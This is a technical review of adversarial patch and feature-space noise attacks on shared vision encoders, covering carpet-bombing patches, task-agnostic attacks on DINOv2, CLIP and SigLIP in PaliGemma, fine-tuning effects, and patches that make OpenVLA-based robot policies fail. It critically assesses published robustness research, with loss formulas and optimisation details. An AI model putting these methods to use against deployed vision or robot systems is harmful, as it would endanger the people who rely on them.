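The detector lost 13.7 points of mAP, about two thirds of the 20.5 points that the task-specific attack removed. That baseline looks sound, since it matches the drop that Saha and colleagues measured. Their method also has an advantage here, because each of their patches has to work on only one class. One carpet-bombing patch can act on all classes at once, since the feature loss does not depend on class. A loss of 13.7 points without using the head, the classes or the boxes is a good result for the attacker, though it is far from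 a collapse.

On segmentation the two attacks look equal. (By mean accuracy over the classes, the task-specific patch was slightly ahead, at 54.54% against 54.81%, from a clean 78.00%.) But the baseline is much weaker than the one Nesti and colleagues published. They got BiSeNet down to 19% with an EOT patch of the same size. Without EOT, and with the patch fixed at the centre as in the carpet-bombing experiment, they got it down to 5%. The 44.59% is close to what they reported for an EOT patch with a quarter of the area.

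Labarbarie and colleagues say they used the same settings, and they do not comment on the gap. Leaving out the pixels under the patch can't explain it, because the extended version of the earlier study, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022), also leaves them out, and its EOT patch still brought BiSeNet down to 22%. Measured against the published 5%, the carpet-bombing patch did about 40% of the damage that a task-specific patch can do. So the claim that it equals the best segmentation attack should be set aside, though the drop of 26 points is still valid.

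### What an ordinary square would have done

Labarbarie and colleagues report no test with a random or plain patch, so their figures don't show how much of each drop comes from the computed pattern and how much from covering part of the image. Other experiments provide most of the missing evidence.

For YOLOv2 the match is nearly exact. The white and random-noise squares that did no harm in Saha and colleagues' tests had the same size and position as the carpet-bombing patch, and the images were the same size. The 13.7 points therefore almost certainly come from the patch's pattern.

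For BiSeNet, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* reports 65% with a random patch of 300 × 600 pixels, 4 points below the clean score. The 65% is a better control than the 54% in the study's first version because it excludes the pixels under the patch, as the carpet-bombing experiment does. The match isn't perfect, because the random patch moved around near the centre and changed size. On these figures, about 22 of the 26 points lost are due to the computed pattern.

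The ResNet-50 experiment has no matching control, but another of the group's results can serve as one. They pasted the ResNet-50 patch into images for a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family that they had not used to make the patch. Accuracy fell from 70.14% to 62.99%. That 7-point drop includes any loss from covering a corner of the image. If covering the corner lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy by a similar amount, at least 68 of the 75 points it lost come from the pattern.

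The same figures also weaken the claim by Labarbarie and colleagues that the patch has a "moderate effect" on an unknown network. That claim refers to these 7 points on ResNet-18. A plain square might have had as large an effect, so the result may show no transfer at all.

### Why noise transferred and the patch did not

Labarbarie and colleagues originally set out to combine two advantages, not to make a patch that was independent of the task. A patch needs no access to the pixels of the whole image, and noise made from features had transferred to unknown networks. They hoped that a patch made from features would have both advantages. To test this, they made noise and a patch with the same feature loss on the last block of a ResNet-50, then tried each on ResNet-18.

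| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, used to make the attack | ResNet-18, not used |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.06 | 70.14 |
| With noise | 16.13 | 33.19 |
| With the patch | 0.69 | 62.99 |

The patch did more damage than the noise to ResNet-50, the network it was made on, but far less to ResNet-18. The noise reduced performance by about 60 points on ResNet-50 and about 37 on ResNet-18, so 62% of its damage carried over, compared with 9% for the patch.

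The comparison is weakened because Labarbarie and colleagues don't report ε, the bound that limits the strength of the noise. A larger ε would have done more harm to both networks, and strong enough noise harms a network even if its pattern is random. They also didn't test random noise. The difference in how much carried over is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages depend on the unreported ε.

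They then tried to explain the difference by looking at which features each attack changes. For each of 1,000 images, they listed the fifty features in ResNet-50's last block that changed most. The patch mostly changed the same features from image to image. Only about 13% of all features ever appeared on its lists, and 4.5% appeared for at least half of the images. With noise, 96.6% of features appeared for some images but fewer than half, and only 0.7% appeared for half or more.

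The same few features fill most of the lists. The block has 2,048 features, so 4.5% is about 92 of them. If each of the 92 appears on at least half of the lists, together they fill at least 46 of the 50 places on an average list. The patch also moved features about eight times as far as the noise did, and the features it moved most were different from those the noise moved most.

The concentration may come from the encoder, if changing a small area of pixels moves some features much more easily than others. It probably does not come from the loss, which weights every feature map equally.

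If the noise transferred because of the features it moved, a patch that moved the same features should transfer too. Labarbarie and colleagues tested this with a "mimetic" attack. They restricted the loss for a new patch to the features that noise had moved in at least half of the images, and the loss for new noise to the features the old patch tended to move. The new patch moved its assigned features about ten times as far as the old patch had. The restricted loss hardly redirected the noise, which moved most features about as far as before.

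Both restricted attacks did less damage to ResNet-50 than the originals, and neither did more damage to ResNet-18. The paper refers to a table for the accuracies, but the table does not contain them, so the only evidence for this result is the paper's written description. If that description is correct, the choice of features does not explain why noise transfers.

They also mapped where in the image the features changed. On ResNet-50, the patch strongly changed the features around it, while the noise changed features everywhere. On ResNet-18, the patch had almost no effect on its surroundings, and the noise had a weaker effect than on ResNet-50. The maps do not explain why the patch fails on ResNet-18, but they show that the encoder hardly responds to the pattern, so the failure happens before the head is involved.

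### How a local change can break a whole classification

If the patch changes only the features near its corner, as the maps suggest, it is odd that a ResNet-50 gets almost every image wrong. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on how the network combines its features.

For a 224 × 224 image, the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 × 7 = 49 cells. The network averages them before the head computes the class scores. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1 point in each of 45 cells, and the patch makes "dog" lead by 20 points in each of the four cells around it. The average lead for "cat" is then (45 − 80) / 49, or about −0.7, so the four cells change the answer to "dog".

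Yu and colleagues measured such extremes on a ResNet-50, with patches that covered 5% of the image. For each layer, they divided the average change at the centre of the patch by the average size of the clean features. The ratio grew with depth, from about 1.05 in an early block to 3.39 in the last one. The change was greatest at the patch and faded with distance, roughly following a bell curve. Nearly all of the influence on a cell in a deep layer comes from pixels close by, although in theory the cell can depend on pixels from the whole image.

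They made their patches with a class loss, and the largest changes lay directly under the patch, an area that the carpet-bombing loss excludes. The mechanism should still apply, because the mask affects only the attacker's loss, and the network's average still includes the cells under the patch.

This would also explain why the other two tasks held up better. A detector or a segmentation network makes a separate decision for each place in the image, so extreme features in one corner can't outweigh the rest. They disrupt nearby decisions and, through context, some further away. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) mapped the extent of this effect on YOLOv2, using the task-specific patch of Saha and colleagues, aimed at people, in the same corner. The patch pushed the probability of "person" close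 to zero in almost a quarter of the image and affected the rest less. The three carpet-bombing experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that averaging makes the difference, but their results are consistent with that explanation.

### A fine-tuned encoder is a different target

Engineers often download a public encoder and fine-tune it, meaning they continue its training on their own task. An attacker could download the same encoder and make a patch using the public weights. To fool the engineers' model, the patch would have to still work on the fine-tuned weights.

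Labarbarie and colleagues tested this by making a patch that disturbed the last layer of a Darknet-19 network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They then fine-tuned the network into a YOLOv2 detector on Pascal VOC, saved a copy every 300 training iterations, and measured how far the original patch moved each copy's features on 1,000 ImageNet images.

The disturbance caused by the patch shrank quickly and sharply during training. After 600 iterations, only two saved copies into the training, the patch most affected a different set of features, including some it had barely affected in the original network. The group could still make a new patch for each saved copy, so the detector had not become resistant to patches in general.

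One possible explanation is that the weights change so fast that the original network soon stops being a useful guide. Another is that the network reorganises which features matter. The test measured how far features moved, not the detector's mAP, so it does not show how many objects the old patch would still have hidden. It would probably have hidden few, given how little the features moved.

The group's benchmarking study supports the same conclusion for patches made with a task loss. Labarbarie and colleagues made a patch to hide people from one YOLOv2 network and tried it on another with the same architecture but different weights. The patch lowered the average precision for people from 76.13% to 59.47% on the first network, but the score stayed at 75.55% on the second.

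A patch made on a public encoder should keep its effect if the developer froze the encoder and trained only a new head. If the developer fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker probably needs the fine-tuned weights, which companies are less likely to publish. This considerably narrows the range of realistic targets. However, the evidence comes from one architecture and one training run, and gentler fine-tuning might preserve more of the effect.

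### What "task unknown" means here

The attack needs the encoder's weights, which is one reason to doubt the claim of "almost no requirement". Another is that the experiments were set up using knowledge of the task, even though the loss uses neither the head nor the label.

For example, the patch was in the corner for classification and detection but in the centre for segmentation. An attacker who did not know the task would have had no basis for choosing between these positions, or for choosing the patch's size or how to optimise it. The segmentation patch used a different optimisation algorithm and 200 passes over its 250 images. There was a good reason for these choices, because they made the comparisons with earlier attacks fairer, but they also mean that nobody tested an attacker who did not know the task.

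An attacker can also infer the task from the weights. The segmentation patch disturbed the last two layers of the Context Path, a module of the segmentation network BiSeNet, and an attacker who holds those weights can work out what they are for. An attacker who has a Darknet-19 taken from a finished YOLOv2 would probably know the task too. An attacker is most plausibly ignorant of the task when the target is a general-purpose encoder that developers use unchanged under many heads.

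Labels entered the detection experiment by a side door. The images used to make the patch had no objects in the top-left corner, and finding such images takes box annotations. The loss itself doesn't need this selection, and an attacker could probably skip it. (The group also made patches from entirely different collections of images, and the ResNet-50 fared just as badly.)

Training and testing at a single position is a further help to the attacker that a real scene would not provide. The group did not move the carpet-bombing patch, but in the benchmarking study Labarbarie and colleagues did move the task-specific patch against people, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. At its original position it had cost 16.7 points of average precision. In the opposite corner it cost 4.1, about a quarter as much. (The clean scores differ, 76.13% and 80.01%, because each position needs its own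 set of images without people under the patch.)

Nesti and colleagues saw a similar loss of effect with patches made without EOT. Their patch that cut BiSeNet's mIoU to 5% was fixed at the centre of flat images. When they put a patch made without EOT on a billboard in a driving simulator, the mIoU in one scene was 42%, compared with 44% for a random pattern and 36% for a patch made with EOT. The carpet-bombing patch was also made at a fixed position without EOT, so its figures are best read as results for an attacker who edits the same pixels in every image. It may be possible to add EOT to the feature loss. The same group later used EOT in a different feature-space attack, described in *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make unknown classifiers predict a chosen class.

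The most important gap is in the evidence that one patch can affect several tasks. According to the abstract, the attack lowers scores on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes without using knowledge of the three tasks. The loss does not use that knowledge, but the experiments used three encoders and three patches, and each patch was tested on only one head. The results show that one method works on three tasks, which is useful to an attacker but weaker than showing that one patch breaks all three.

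"Task unknown" in this work therefore means that the attacker knows the encoder, including its exact weights, but not the head. Later papers state this condition explicitly. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the encoder but may not know the head or even the task. In *TAPDreamer*, the attacker has a robot's public encoder and some images from one task, but cannot access the parts that predict what will happen and choose the robot's movements.

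Labarbarie and colleagues expected a single patch to fool every network built on the same encoder. The loss gives some reason to expect this, since it is identical for all these networks. But each head uses the features differently, so a disturbance that ruins one head's output could lie mostly in directions that don't affect another's. A direct test would freeze one encoder, attach several heads, and test them all with the same patch.

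## Can one attack disturb several tasks that share an encoder?

Two groups showed in 2025 that adversarial noise computed from an encoder's features can disturb several tasks at once. There is much less evidence that adversarial patches can do the same.

This question matters more now that many developers build on a few public encoders, such as Meta's DINOv2, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP. They download one, freeze its weights and train a small head for their own task. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack on the shared encoder then threatens every task built on it. They also explain why developers may leave an encoder frozen even when they have the resources to retrain it. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, relies on a learned match between image features and language, and fine-tuning the encoder can break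 that match. PaliGemma, for example, combines a frozen SigLIP with the language model Gemma. An attacker can download the same SigLIP without knowing what anyone uses it for.

### Noise made from the features

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues attacked vision transformers, the type of network used in most of these encoders. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square tiles and computes a list of features, called a token, for each tile. An additional "class token" summarises the whole image. (Researchers usually call the tiles "patches", but they have nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

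The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and altered images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Computing it requires no label or task head.

The attack first has to centre the features by subtracting their average over many images. Suppose a cat gives the features (10, 1) and a dog gives (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, because both contain the same large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. In practice, centring helped the attack on all four encoders tested, but only slightly. The largest gain was on MAE, where centring lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

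Pulfer and colleagues computed new noise for each image in 50 gradient steps. To compare attacks fairly, they fixed the overall distortion at a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. At 40 decibels it is about 6.5, so a typical pixel value changes by about 2.5 levels, or 1% of the range.

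### Attacks on one task, tested on another

They trained a classification head and a segmentation head on a frozen DINOv2. They then attacked the encoder through its features and, for comparison, through each head's task loss. The scores below are percentages on Pascal VOC, for a small DINOv2 with 21 million parameters and a larger one with 85 million.

| Noise computed from | Small: accuracy | Small: mIoU | Larger: accuracy | Larger: mIoU |
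|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Tile tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification loss | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

This experiment tests the same attack on two heads that share one encoder. It is close to the experiment that the carpet-bombing work lacked, though it uses noise. Noise aimed at the tile tokens did almost as much damage to each task as noise made for that task. On the larger network, it lowered mIoU further than the segmentation attack did. The segmentation attack was probably a weak baseline, since a plain segmentation loss makes a poor attack.

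The paper did not test random noise of the same strength. But JPEG compression at quality 50, which usually alters an image more than the attack does, lowered the small network's accuracy by only half a point and its mIoU by 0.2 points, so ordinary distortion can't explain the collapse.

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks made for one task have limited effect on others, but their figures support this only for attacks made against segmentation. Under that noise, the small network's classifier still labelled 40.6% of images correctly. Noise made to break classification cut mIoU from 81.4% to 19.8%, which is 85% of the drop that the segmentation attack caused.

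The design of the segmentation head may explain the asymmetry. In the paper's comparison of different encoders, the head receives the class token together with every tile token. If the head in this experiment worked the same way, noise that corrupts the class token would affect the decision at every pixel. The example images fit this explanation, because after a classification attack objects often keep their outlines and only their class changes. A segmentation head that does not use the class token might be less affected by this attack.

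The same feature loss also worked on other encoders and tasks:

| Encoder | Task and measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | finding photographs of the same building, mAP | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| CLIP | naming ImageNet classes without a trained head, accuracy | 55.95 | 0.03 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma | captioning, CIDEr (similarity to human captions) | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma | yes/no questions, accuracy | 95.9 | 76.0 |
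| SigLIP in PaliGemma | questions about numbers, accuracy | 72.5 | 38.7 |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma | other questions, accuracy | 76.9 | 41.6 |

The attacker never ran Gemma, the much larger part of PaliGemma. Under attack, PaliGemma described three dogs near a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse. The attack harmed question answering less than captioning, perhaps because a language model can often guess an answer from the wording of the question.

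### Attacking attention

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), Silva, Becattini and Seidenari instead target attention, the weights that set how much information each token takes from the others in each layer of a transformer. Their loss is the average product of each clean attention weight and the corresponding weight under attack, and they choose the noise to minimize it. If a token's clean weights on three tiles are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the products sum to 0.66 before the attack. If the attack changes the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum falls to 0.17, and the token now takes most of its information from the third tile rather than the first.

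They combined this with an embedding loss, which measures the distance between the clean and altered features. This distance must be large for the attack to work, but the paper's formula, read literally, would make it small. Like the Geneva group, they spread the noise over the whole image and used no labels.

| Task and measure | Clean | Attention loss | Embedding loss | Both | Task's own loss |
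|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, successful attacks (%) | – | 86.4 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Captioning, CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 | – |
| Segmentation, mIoU (%) | 42.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Depth estimation, error | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 2.60 |

(The noise bound ε was 2/255 for classification and 8/255 for the other tasks. CIDEr is on a scale 100 times smaller than in the previous table.)

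Silva and colleagues conclude that the embedding loss works better against tasks that depend on the overall content of an image, and the attention loss against tasks that need spatial detail. The classification and captioning results support this. For depth estimation, the difference between the two losses is small on this encoder, though larger on a bigger one. Both losses severely degrade segmentation.

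Depth is the clearest exception to the claim that a task-agnostic attack works nearly as well as a task-specific one. The combined attack raised the depth error by 0.97, less than half the 2.11 from an attack on the depth head. The segmentation and depth heads used the same type of encoder but were tested on different photographs, so the study doesn't show a single altered image disrupting both tasks.

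### Choosing the wrong answer without knowing the classes

These attacks only push features away from their original values. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead pulls them towards the features of a "threat image" that the attacker picks.

An untargeted attack may move features in directions that a particular head ignores. But if an altered image has exactly the same features as the threat image, every head that reads only those features must give both images the same output. The attacker therefore doesn't need a list of classes, although without the head they can't be sure which class it assigns to the threat image.

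In practice the match is only approximate. Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders on classification. When they trained their noise generator on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs, and attacked an animal classifier, the classifier assigned the altered images to the threat image's class 61% of the time on average, with rates from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. The method makes separate noise for each image, so it is less like a patch than the word "targeted" might suggest.

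### What carries over to a patch

An attacker can use the feature losses as they are to optimise the pixels of a patch, because these losses do not depend on the shape of the change. The carpet-bombing attack optimised a patch in this way with an earlier loss. The success rates do not carry over to patches, for several reasons.

Noise can alter every tile of an image, whereas a patch of 50 × 50 pixels on a 224 × 224 image touches at most 25 of the 256 tiles in a transformer with 14-pixel tiles. The patch can affect the other tiles only through attention, which connects every tile directly to every other. In a ResNet, the effect of a patch fades with distance. Even in a transformer, the effect may be too weak to break segmentation on the far side of the image.

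The noise was also made separately for each image, while a useful patch has to work on images its maker has never seen. A patch version of the newer losses would probably need a mask like the one in the carpet-bombing loss, so that damage to the tokens under the patch does not count toward the loss.

A patch has one advantage over the noise because its contrast is unlimited. A patch that covers 5% of the image and changes pixel values there by 100 levels gives a PSNR of about 21 decibels and a mean squared change 77 times that of the noise. A patch could therefore have a larger effect than the noise did.

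### Patches made on shared encoders

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, designed a universal patch for an attacker who has a public encoder but knows neither the task nor its data. A small generator network turns a fixed random input into a single pattern, which they paste into many images. They train the generator to push the features of each patched image away from those of its clean version.

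A large move in feature space may not change an image's class, so their loss also rewards changes in the image's fine texture, which networks rely on heavily. They tested the noise and patch forms of the method on classification and image retrieval. Both tasks can work from a single summary of the whole image, so they are easier to disturb together than classification and segmentation would be.

More recent patch results support parts of the idea. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a universal patch for CLIP-type encoders that process infrared images. Patches optimised on one infrared dataset and tested on others succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on average against OpenAI's CLIP, and less often against three other versions of CLIP. This is good evidence that a patch can carry over to new images on the same encoder, but not that it can carry over to new tasks.

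Attacks on robot policies are the closest test of whether one patch can disturb several tasks. In *TAPDreamer*, a patch displaces the features of a frozen public encoder, and the attacker reuses that patch across a robot's tasks. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), a patch transferred much better from a model that shared the target's visual encoder than from one that shared only the target's language model.

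In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a patch made on the network PIDNet-L lowered that network's score from 0.90 to 0.79 but harmed other networks practically no more than a random patch did. The networks all segmented street scenes but had no common encoder, so knowing the task was not enough to make the patch transfer.

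### Classifier patches tried on detectors

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested whether patches made for classification would also harm detection. They took the ten ImageNet patches that Pintor and colleagues had optimised on three older classifiers and pasted them into COCO images. They then added natural noise of the kinds that cameras and damaged files produce. The scores are mAP, in percent.

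| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

Kumar and Agarwal's table has no column for noise alone, so it can't support their conclusion that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classification to detection. Faster R-CNN lost 3.3 points with the patch and another 12.7 when they added noise, but noise might have caused most of that second drop without any patch. They could easily have run this control, because their dataset contains 4,800 noisy images without patches, which they used to test programs that detect patches.

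The smaller drop has a similar problem. A plain square of the same size would also cover objects, and they did not test one, so the loss of 3 to 4 points is an upper estimate of the computed pattern's effect.

The classifier results give some reason to think that noise can strengthen a patch. On a ResNet-50, adding one type of noise lowered accuracy from 61% to 20% and raised "attack success" from 7% to 28%. The 7% is too low to include every error, so it presumably counts only images assigned to the patch's target class. Noise alone would rarely produce that class. The detector test has no comparable measure.

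Judging by the named architectures, these detectors did not use any of the three classifiers as their encoder. The experiment therefore tests transfer to a new network and a new task at once, so its weak result is not evidence against attacks on a shared encoder.

### What breaks the sharing

Several of these papers define a successful attack as one that still works after fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker whose noise remains effective after the developer has adapted the encoder. Whether a real attack still works depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights.

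Pulfer and colleagues computed adversarial noise using three public encoders and tested it on fine-tuned copies. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds small correction matrices during training. The figures are classification accuracy under the feature attack, in percent.

| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
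|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the effect, as in the carpet-bombing group's Darknet-19 test, but LoRA removed little of it. This matters because LoRA is popular and needs little compute, and a developer who uses it may wrongly assume that the adapted encoder is no longer the public one.

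Changing the task and fine-tuning the model together give a similar result. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared the original CLIP with DenseCLIP, a detector built by fine-tuning it. Noise made on CLIP cut its success at finding the right caption from 46.24% to 0.1%, but lowered DenseCLIP's mAP only from 24.0% to 20.3%. Noise made on DenseCLIP reduced the mAP to zero but left caption retrieval at 42.08%. Noise optimised for both models still left retrieval at 39.1%, because the detector's gradients dominated.

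They solved this by using three quarters of the noise budget on the detector first and the rest on CLIP. This reduced mAP to 5.1% and retrieval to 0.24%. But the attacker then needs the weights and task loss of the fine-tuned detector, so attacking both tasks this way means dropping the assumption that the task is unknown.

The attack's effect also depends on which layer it targets. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the tile tokens of the last of DINOv2's twelve layers, accuracy fell to 0.1%. It fell to only 72.6% when they attacked the fifth layer, but to 18.7% when they attacked the third, and they do not explain this pattern. Their heads use features from the last layer. A head that uses an earlier layer might be less affected, so an attacker who has the encoder may still need to know which of its features the target uses.

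Two systems that share an encoder may give it different versions of the same image. One may shrink a photograph to 224 pixels while the other keeps it larger, which changes both the noise and how the tiles divide the scene. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their noise does not withstand resizing or flipping. In later tests by Belousov and colleagues, mirroring each attacked image raised retrieval from 0.46% to 82.02%.

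That weakness comes from how the noise was optimised. The same tests included an attack that averages its gradients over randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies, much as EOT does for patches. Against this attack, mirroring restored retrieval to only 4.02%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's input size could likewise optimise a patch over a range of sizes, but the patch would then have to work at all of them.

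## Can one patch disrupt a robot whatever it is told to do?

In simulation, a single patch can make a robot arm fail at many tasks, including tasks that were not used to make the patch. The patch is much more effective when the attacker knows which object the robot will handle. Few studies have measured its effect on real robots.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet". Most of these studies attack OpenVLA, a public model with 7 billion parameters, or a policy derived from it. It works in four steps, as Lu, Yu and colleagues describe in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025):

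1. Two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, process the image, and OpenVLA joins their features.
2. A small network, the projector, converts these features into tokens of the kind a language model uses for words.
3. A language model processes the image tokens together with the instruction.
4. An action head turns the result into a movement.

The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. A wrong movement therefore also changes the images that follow.

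The network outputs each movement as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. This format is the same for every instruction. In this field, "task" means the instruction or job, not a type of output such as classes or boxes. An attacker who doesn't know the task still knows the output format, which makes the problem easier than the one the carpet-bombing patch addressed.

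Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each. The tasks in Long take more steps. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task within a step limit.

### What the first patches needed

OpenVLA picks most of the seven numbers from 256 evenly spaced values, much as a classifier picks a class. But a wrong choice may be harmless, because neighbouring values produce almost the same movement. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes losses that take distance into account. One averages the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and pulls this average towards the end of the range farthest from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch pulls the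 average towards 1. Another loss turns the arm away from its correct direction, and a third pulls it towards a movement the attacker chose.

All three need gradients through the whole model. The losses that push the robot away from the correct movement also require that movement, the equivalent of a true label, which the group took from recorded demonstrations.

### One surrogate and a loss on its features

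Lu and colleagues wanted a patch that would work on policies whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Their method, UPA-RFAS, uses gradients from one surrogate model, OpenVLA, and never queries the target. Its main loss is computed in feature space, after the projector, so it doesn't require knowing the robot's correct movements.

One part of this loss adds up the absolute changes that the patch causes in the features. The other is a contrastive term, which compares images within a batch. For image i it is

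L_con = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the clean features of image i and the patched features of image j, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The attack maximises this term. Lu and colleagues used batches of two images. Suppose the clean features of the first image have a similarity of 0.9 to the patched features of the same image and 0.4 to those of the second. The term is then about 0.001. If the patch lowers the 0.9 to 0.3, the term rises to about 1.6, because the first image's clean features are now more similar to the patched features of the second image than to its own.

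The optimisation has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop holds the patch fixed and computes faint noise (ε = 2/255) that reduces the patch's effect on the features. The outer loop then holds the noise fixed and optimises the patch to work despite it, placing the patch at random positions and angles. The idea comes from image classifiers, where attacks transfer better if they are made on networks trained to resist noise. Training a large VLA to resist noise would take too much computation, so the inner loop imitates the effect of that training for each image.

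Two further terms in the outer loop are specific to VLAs. An attention term selects the instruction tokens with the highest attention on the clean image. It rewards the patch for increasing the share of these tokens' attention that goes to it, and penalises increases elsewhere in the image. A text-mismatch term moves the features of the patch area towards those of stock phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and away from those of the current instruction. This term requires each training image's instruction, though the finished patch is the same for all of them.

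### When a shift in one model carries over to another

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the patch should transfer. They assume that a linear map roughly converts the surrogate's features into the target's:

f_T(x) = f_S(x) A + e(x)

f_S and f_T are the features of the surrogate and the target, A is a matrix, and e(x) is the part that the map misses. Let Δ_S and Δ_T be the shifts that the patch causes in the two sets of features. If the patch changes e by no more than ε_E in length, then

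‖Δ_T‖ ≥ σ_min(A) × ‖Δ_S‖ − ε_E

The smallest singular value, σ_min(A), is the smallest factor by which A can scale a vector's length. The target's shift equals Δ_S A plus the change in e. The first term has a length of at least σ_min(A) × ‖Δ_S‖, and the second can cancel at most ε_E of it, so the target shifts by at least σ_min(A) × ‖Δ_S‖ − ε_E.

For example, if A multiplies the first of two features by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, σ_min is 0.5. If the patch shifts the surrogate's features by (6, 8), a distance of 10, A maps this shift to (5.4, 4), a distance of about 6.7. With ε_E = 2, the target's features must then move by at least about 4.7. The bound guarantees only 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 because it does not use the direction of the shift. If the second factor were 0.1, the bound would be 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, which is uninformative because a distance can't be negative.

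To check the assumption, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map between the features of two policies. The map accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features (R² ≈ 0.654). They also found correlations close to 1 along the best-matched directions.

This supports the idea that the policies share much of their feature space, but it doesn't establish the bound, because R² is an average over the features and σ_min depends on the worst direction. If a single direction in the surrogate has no counterpart in the target, σ_min is zero however good the average fit. With thousands of features, at least one such direction seems likely. Lu and colleagues report neither σ_min nor ε_E. Their loss also measures shifts by summed absolute changes, and the bound for that measure divides σ_min by the square root of the number of features, which is 64 for 4,096 features.

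A patch may still transfer when the guarantee is weak, because it may move features mainly along the shared directions. But as with the carpet-bombing patch, it can shift the features a lot without changing the output.

### Success on unseen policies

Lu and colleagues made patches using two versions of the surrogate, one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long and one trained on recordings of real robots. They call the results "simulated" and "physical", but both sets come from the LIBERO simulator. Each patch covered about 5% of the image and was placed to avoid covering objects. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites, with 100 runs per suite. "Best earlier patch" is the most damaging patch made with the earlier white-box objectives that they reused for comparison.

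| Target policy | No patch | Best earlier patch, simulation surrogate | UPA-RFAS, simulation surrogate | Best earlier patch, real-data surrogate | UPA-RFAS, real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65.00 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | 97.00 | 60.75 | 43.50 | 84.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 88.50 | 86.00 | 89.00 | 83.50 |

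OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, so the large drops in the first two rows show transfer between related models. π0 has a different architecture and different training data, and its drop was only 6 to 8.5 points. Lu and colleagues did not test a random patch in these transfer experiments, so some of that small drop may come from simply adding an object to the picture.

Results also varied between suites. With the surrogate fine-tuned on Long, the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT policies succeeded in 3% of runs on Long but 66% on Spatial. The patch was universal in that it stayed the same across instructions, but it worked far better on the kind of task used to make it.

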